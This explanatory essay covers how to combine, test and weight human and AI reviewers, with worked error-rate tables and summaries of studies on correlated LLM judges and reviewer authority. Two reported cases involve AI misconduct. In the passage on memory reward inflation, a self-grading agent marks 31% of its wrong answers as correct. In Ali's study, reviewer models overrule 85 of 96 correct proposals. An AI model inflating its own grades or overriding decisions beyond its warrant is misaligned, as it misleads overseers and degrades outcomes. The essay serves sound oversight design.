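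Adding another check can also make people put less effort into their own. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the American political scientist Scott Sagan argued that more guards might not make nuclear sites safer. Guards who know that others are watching may leave the work to them, and managers who feel safer may take more risks. Each new guard could also be a traitor who defeats the other protections from inside.

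Suppose a human reviewer catches 80 of 100 faults, and a new AI reviewer catches half of whatever the person misses. Together they catch 90. If the person relies on the AI and now catches only 60, the two together catch 80, the same number the person caught alone, but with added cost and false alarms.

Sagan wrote about organisations and had no data on AI, but some of the studies described earlier fit the argument. Programmers who received CriticGPT's comments added fewer of their own. When British breast-screening readers could see an AI's prompts, they caught fewer of the cancers it had missed. In both cases, the people were still formally responsible for the whole review.

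## When to trust, combine or leave out a stronger reviewer

A team that can use both reviewers from the worked example doesn't have to choose between them. Of 1,000 items, 50 are faulty. X catches 90% of the faults and rejects 2% of the correct items, while Y catches 98% and rejects 30%. Suppose their errors are independent, so that X missing a fault doesn't change the chance that Y misses it, and X rejecting a correct item doesn't change the chance that Y rejects it. The team can then work out the effect of any combination by multiplying the rates.

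| Rule | Faults missed | Correct items rejected | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| X alone | 5 | 19 | 97.6% |
| Y alone | 1 | 285 | 71.4% |
| Reject if either rejects | 0.1 | 298 | 70.2% |
| Reject only if both reject | 5.9 | 5.7 | 98.8% |

Letting either reviewer block an item catches nearly all faults but also blocks almost a third of the correct items. Requiring both to reject an item gives more right decisions than either reviewer alone, and misses only about one more fault than X does.

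### What each verdict is worth

Bayes' rule gives the chance that an item is faulty once both verdicts are known. It divides the number of faulty items with that pair of verdicts by the total number of items with that pair.

| Verdicts | Items | Faulty items among them | Chance that an item is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reject | 49.8 | 44.1 | 89% |
| Only X rejects | 14.2 | 0.9 | 6% |
| Only Y rejects | 284.2 | 4.9 | 2% |
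| Neither rejects | 651.8 | 0.1 | 0.02% |

An item that X rejects has a 70% chance of being faulty. That chance rises to 89% if Y also rejects the item and falls to 6% if Y accepts it. Y's acceptances are more informative than its rejections because Y rarely accepts a faulty item but often rejects a correct one. The team could save money by showing Y only the 64 items that X rejects. Y would accept about 13 of the 19 correct items among them and about one faulty item.

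The best rule depends on how harmful a miss is. The team should reject items with a given pair of verdicts if the harm from the faulty ones would exceed the harm from rejecting the correct ones. If a miss is less than about 15 times as harmful as a false rejection, it should reject only when both reviewers do. Above about 57 times, it should reject when either does. Between those figures, it should follow X and leave Y out, even if Y is free, because nothing Y reports would change a decision. (The team would do best with no review at all below 0.13 times, and by rejecting everything above about 6,500 times.)

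### When reviewers make the same mistakes

These results depend on the reviewers making independent errors. Suppose instead that Y rejects every correct item that X rejects, and that X also misses the one fault that Y misses. Requiring both to reject an item then gives the same decisions as using X alone, and letting either one veto it gives the same decisions as using Y alone.

Partial overlap also reduces the gain. If Y wrongly rejects 60% rather than 30% of the correct items that X rejects, requiring both to reject produces 11.4 false rejections instead of 5.7. The chance that a jointly rejected item is faulty falls from 89% to 79%.

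Language-model judges overlap a great deal. One way to measure this is to convert a panel of n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r),

where r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39, which made nine judges worth only 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

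*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a panel of ten judges is worth 3.51 independent ones. The judges still shared errors when they differed in model family, prompt style or training seed. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), taking five votes from a small Qwen model instead of one raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. A team that wants to add a second reviewer therefore has to measure how often both reviewers are wrong on the same case.

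### Weighting the votes

The classic argument for adding reviewers is Condorcet's jury theorem, from the 18th century. If voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the accuracy of a majority vote approaches 100% as their number grows. Three voters who are each right 70% of the time reach 78% together, and eleven reach 92%. But if each is right 30% of the time, a majority of eleven is right only 8% of the time.

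A majority vote gives every voter the same weight. If their accuracies differ and the team knows them, the best method gives each voter a weight of log(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the chance that the voter is right. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025) gives the example of five experts who are right 60%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90% of the time. Their weights are about 0.41, 0.41, 0.41, 0.85 and 2.2, so the best expert outweighs the other four combined. Following that expert gives the right answer 90% of the time, compared with 82% for a simple majority.

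With only two experts who both beat chance, the same rule always follows the better one. That seems to conflict with the result for X and Y, where requiring both to reject was more accurate than X alone. The difference is that the simple rule assumes that each expert is equally accurate on faulty and correct items, and that the two kinds are equally common. With catch rate c and false rejection rate f, a rejection gets the weight log(c ÷ f) and an acceptance gets log((1 − c) ÷ (1 − f)):

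| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a rejection | +3.8 | +1.2 |
| Weight of an acceptance | −2.3 | −3.6 |

The total starts at −2.9 because correct items outnumber faulty ones by 19 to 1. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the team should reject an item when the total is above zero. If X and Y both reject, the total is about +2.1, so the team should reject the item. If X rejects and Y accepts, the total is −2.7, so the team should accept it.

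### Estimating how good each reviewer is

In practice, nobody knows the accuracies exactly. Abramowitz and colleagues study a chair who has to estimate them, like the senior researchers who oversee reviewers at a conference. The chair never learns the right answers and judges each expert by how often the expert's answers match the chair's own.

Even a poor chair can do well this way. A chair who is right 60% of the time agrees with the 90% expert only 58% of the time, which badly understates that expert's ability. But the chair still ranks the experts correctly, and in the five-expert example, the chair's weights give 89.8% accuracy, almost the maximum.

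The researchers also simulated groups of five experts whose accuracies were spread evenly between 50% and 100%. A simple majority vote was right 89.7% of the time. Adding one chair raised this to 93.6%, and up to nine more chairs made no difference. The benefit disappears if some people are worse than chance. A chair who is usually wrong gives good experts negative weights, and in most simulations that included such people, taking one member out of the group to serve as chair lowered the group's accuracy.

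An expert's agreement with the chair shows ability only if the two make independent errors. A language model that rates other models by how often they agree with it would overrate those that share its mistakes. Checking the models' answers against known answers avoids this problem.

### One approval or two

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985) study the same choice in organisations. They compare two ways for a pair of fallible evaluators to select projects. In a hierarchy, both must approve a project. In what they call a polyarchy, a project that one evaluator rejects gets a second chance with the other. If the evaluators' error rates are the same in both systems, the polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones.

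The two systems differ only on projects with mixed reviews, so the better system is the one that handles those well. If the average project with mixed reviews would make a profit, a second chance is better, and otherwise two approvals are better. For two equally good reviewers with independent errors and a base rate of b, requiring two approvals does less harm if

b × c(1 − c) × M > (1 − b) × f(1 − f) × F,

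where M is the harm from a miss and F the harm from a false rejection. Two reviewers like X should each have a veto if a miss is more than about 4 times as harmful as a false rejection. For two reviewers like Y, the figure is about 204, because most of their mixed reviews concern correct items.

Sah and Stiglitz then let the evaluators choose how strict to be. Each can be more lenient in the hierarchy than in the polyarchy, because the other evaluator also checks every project that goes ahead. This can reverse which system is better. With fixed error rates, a larger share of bad projects favours the hierarchy, but in one example with adjustable strictness, the polyarchy was more profitable when fewer than half the projects were good. A team that adds a second veto should therefore reconsider how strict the first reviewer needs to be. If both reviewers stay as strict as they would be alone,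 together they may reject too much.

### When sharing confidence helps

Two reviewers can also discuss a disagreement. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Optimally interacting minds* with pairs of people who saw two brief displays of striped patches. Each person privately chose the display in which a patch had slightly higher contrast. If they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint answer.

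The researchers measured each person's sensitivity, or how sharply their answers improved as the difference in contrast grew. The results fitted a model in which the two people share only how confident they are. If their sensitivities are s₁ and s₂, the model predicts that the pair's will be

(s₁ + s₂) ÷ √2.

If two people are equally sensitive, the pair's sensitivity is 41% higher than either person's alone. But if one person's sensitivity is less than about 41% of the other's, the pair does worse than its better member. For example, if their sensitivities are 1 and 0.3, the pair's is 0.92.

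In the first experiment, 15 pairs of people with similar sensitivities did better together than the better member of each pair did alone. The researchers then secretly added noise to one person's display on some trials. When only one person had noise, pairs no longer beat their better member, and most pairs with very unequal sensitivities did worse than that member. Other pairs, who could share their choices but not talk, didn't beat their better member either. Pairs that could talk gained even when nobody told them the right answers.

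*What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2012) suggests why unequal ability harms a pair's decisions. A person's confidence combines the strength of what they saw with how reliable their eyesight is on that trial. A partner who hears only "I'm fairly sure" can't separate the two. If people could share them separately, the pair's sensitivity would be √(s₁² + s₂²), where s₁ and s₂ are the two members' individual sensitivities. This is never lower than the better member's sensitivity.

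These were people looking at patches, so the 41% limit may not apply to AI reviewers. But the reason for it applies to any reviewer that gives only a confidence figure. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* describes later experiments by the psychologist Asher Koriat, in which pairs kept relying on confidence even when it was misleading, and did worse as a result. A reviewer should therefore give its evidence, and the team should test the reviewer's reliability.

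### Testing a reviewer before using it

Such a test could have five steps:

1. Collect real items for which the team knows the right verdict. Where possible, match each faulty item with a correct version, and recheck labels that several reviewers dispute.
2. Run the reviewer with the prompt, documents and tools it will have in use. Record its catch rate and false rejection rate, both overall and for each important kind of fault.
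3. Check whether the reasons it gives for correct rejections identify the real faults.
4. Run the simple check and any existing reviewer on the same items, and count how often they make the same mistakes as the new one.
5. Try the reviewer on live work, with a randomly chosen part of the work going ahead without it. Record how often people act on its true and false findings, and compare the final decisions.

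The team should settle the prompt before the second step, because changes such as asking for the reason first or adding a policy document can shift both error rates. Afterwards, it has to recalculate precision using the real base rate.

An overall score can hide a weakness that matters for a particular job. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had seven judges choose between a sound answer and a flawed one, and reported accuracy by type of flaw. On a set of hard items, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 89.7% of the time overall and Claude Haiku 4.5 80.5%. But when the flaw was a missing qualification, Sonnet was right only 59.2% of the time and Haiku 70.5%.

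The researchers chose those items because at least one of the judges had got them wrong, which could distort the comparison. On another hard set, which they built without looking at the judges' errors, the two judges that were best at noticing omissions still ranked in the bottom three of the seven overall. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. A team reviewing contracts or medical advice, where an omission can do great harm, would still want to test separately how well a reviewer notices omissions.

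Small samples can also make a reviewer look much better than it is. If a reviewer makes no false rejections on n correct items, its true false rejection rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. This is called the "rule of three", and it holds because, at that rate, a run of n correct items with no false rejections would happen only about 5% of the time. After a perfect record on 100 correct items, the rate could be as high as about 3%. At that rate, if the reviewer catches 90% of faults and one item in twenty is faulty, only 61% of the items it rejects would be faulty.

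Shared misses are even harder to measure. Suppose Y misses 2% of faults, and X misses all of those too. A test with 100 faulty items still has a 13% chance of containing no shared misses. If a shared miss would be very harmful, the team needs many more faulty items in the test, or a second check that works differently.

The fifth step is the easiest to skip, but testing the models alone wouldn't have shown how the health workers in Kenya and Nigeria responded to the models' advice.

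### How many labels a judge can save

Expert labels are expensive, so developers hope to combine a few of them with many verdicts from a judge. This can work for estimating an average, such as the share of a model's answers that are correct. Developers take the judge's average score on all the answers, then correct it by the average difference between the experts' scores and the judge's on the answers the experts labelled.

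Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on what this can save. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the labels can't be worth more than

1 ÷ (1 − r²)

times their actual number, where r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, r² can't exceed one half, so the labels are worth at most twice their number. With 500 expert labels, a developer could get an estimate as precise as 1,000 labels would give, but no better.

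A high rate of agreement with experts doesn't remove the limit, because a judge can reach that rate by approving everything a good model writes.

In experiments on multiple-choice questions and conversations, the gain was usually well below a factor of two. It exceeded two when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. A stronger judge can save more expert labels. If it makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, it could at best cut the number of labels needed to a quarter. The limit of two also doesn't apply if judging is much easier than doing the task. The limit assumes that the experts label a random sample, though choosing the sample more cleverly rarely helped much in the experiments.

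Skipping the correction can make scores imprecise and can even reverse the ranking of models. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, and each gets right everything the judge gets right, plus some questions the judge gets wrong. If a developer marks them against the judge's answers, each correct answer that the judge got wrong counts as a mistake, so the best model comes last. Collot and colleagues' result that a judge shrinks the difference between two models without reversing it holds only if the judge's error rates are the same for both.

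Another way to correct an estimate is to build the judge's error rates into it, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes. In its simplest form, the estimated share of faulty items is

(share rejected − f) ÷ (c − f).

Y rejects 33.4% of the 1,000 items, and the formula correctly gives a base rate of 5%. But if a test had measured Y's false rejection rate as 27% instead of 30%, the estimate would be 9%. A judge with a high false rejection rate can still be useful for estimating a base rate, but only if the team has measured its false rejections precisely.

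### Matching authority to the results

The test results should determine how much a reviewer's verdict can do.

| Authority | What happens after a rejection | What the test should show |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | The author reads it and can ignore it | People act on true findings more often than on false ones |
| Flag | Someone checks the item | The faults found are worth the time spent checking |
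| Veto | The item goes no further | The misses prevented outweigh the correct items blocked |
| Overrule | The reviewer's version replaces the original | Repairs outweigh damage in the final results |

X's flags would require about 1.4 checks for each fault found, and Y's about 6.8. If X is already in use, checking the extra items that Y rejects would take 58 checks for each additional fault found. That could be acceptable for software in a pacemaker but hardly for a personal website. A reviewer that isn't worth the effort even as a source of comments should be left out, however capable it is.

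Overruling is the riskiest option because a reviewer can replace a correct decision with a wrong one. Ali (2026) tested a way to limit this risk in *Who May Overrule the Agent?* In each task, one model proposed one of seven policies, and a second model reviewed the proposal and recommended a policy. A policy was acceptable if it stayed within a set distance of what one protected party wanted, and the best policy was the acceptable one with the smallest total distance from everyone's wishes.

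Ali applied two rules to the same reviews. Under broad authority, the reviewer's recommendation always became the decision. Under the "evidence gate", it did so only if the reviewer had correctly recorded figures showing that the proposal broke the limit and the replacement didn't. A program checked the figures against the task data.

With broad authority, both reviewers, Qwen3 8B and Mistral Small 24B, replaced 85 of 96 correct proposals with worse ones. The gate prevented all of these mistakes, and the reviewers still turned proposals that broke the limit into the best policy as often as they did without it. The gate also blocked two improvements by Qwen and six by Mistral to proposals that were acceptable but not the best.

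The gate did much more harm in a second set of tasks, which involved choosing public projects within a budget. The reviewers were good at improving acceptable proposals, but the gate blocked those improvements. This reduced the share of these proposals that ended as the best choice by 51 percentage points with Qwen as the reviewer and 88 with Mistral. Among proposals that broke no limit, the gate did more good than harm with Qwen only if more than 46% were already the best choice. With Mistral, the threshold was 68%.

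Ali also tried giving the reviewers an explicit choice to keep the proposal, replace it or refer it to someone else. Qwen kept all 48 correct proposals, but it also kept 19 of the 48 that broke the limit and improved none of the acceptable ones. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals, but it also found the best policy for 30 of the 48 acceptable ones, improvements the gate would have blocked. Neither model referred a case. An instruction that makes one reviewer cautious may not work on another, whereas the gate doesn't depend on the reviewer's restraint.

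Both models are small, and the tasks are artificial. The gate also needs a program that checks whether a proposal breaks the limit. That program could find the violations without the reviewer, so in these tasks the reviewer helped mainly by suggesting repairs. The gate would be most useful where violations are hard to find but easy to confirm.

### New evidence or a stronger judge

If a reviewer fails the test, a team might replace it with a stronger model or give it more evidence. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) compared these options in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, a study of AI agents that store their past answers with a score for each and reuse them in later tasks. When Claude Haiku 4.5 graded its own answers to factual questions, it marked 31% of the wrong ones as correct.

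The researchers then had other checkers grade the stored answers and used the new grades to lower scores that seemed too high. Before this, the correlation between the stored scores and the truth was 0.22, where 1 would be perfect.

| Checker | Correlation of its grades with the truth | Correlation of the stored scores with the truth afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | −0.04 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.18 | 0.25 |
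| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Average of the three | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Checker with retrieved evidence | 0.76 | 0.81 |

Larger judges did better, but even GPT-5.4 helped only slightly. It tended to misgrade the same answers as Haiku, while the checker with retrieved evidence had little tendency to do so. Even the best possible combination of the three judges, with weights chosen using the correct answers, would have raised the correlation between their grades and the truth only to 0.42.

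The three judges worked from memory, so the comparison shows how valuable evidence was for these questions, but not whether a stronger judge would beat a weaker one if both had it. Factual questions also suit checking against evidence, because someone has usually written down the answer. For a new mathematical proof or an unfamiliar program, the equivalent would be running a proof checker or a test.

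Better evidence still doesn't justify acting on every flag. Suppose that lowering the score of a wrong answer does an amount of good g, and lowering the score of a right one does an amount of harm h. Asadolahi and colleagues show that acting on flags helps on average only if their precision is above

h ÷ (g + h).

If a wrong flag does three times as much harm as a right flag does good, at least three in four flags have to be right to avoid net harm. In a test with database queries, a check with no access to the right answers flagged queries, and 90% of its flags were right. Lowering the scores of the flagged queries raised the agent's accuracy from 54.0% to 56.9%.
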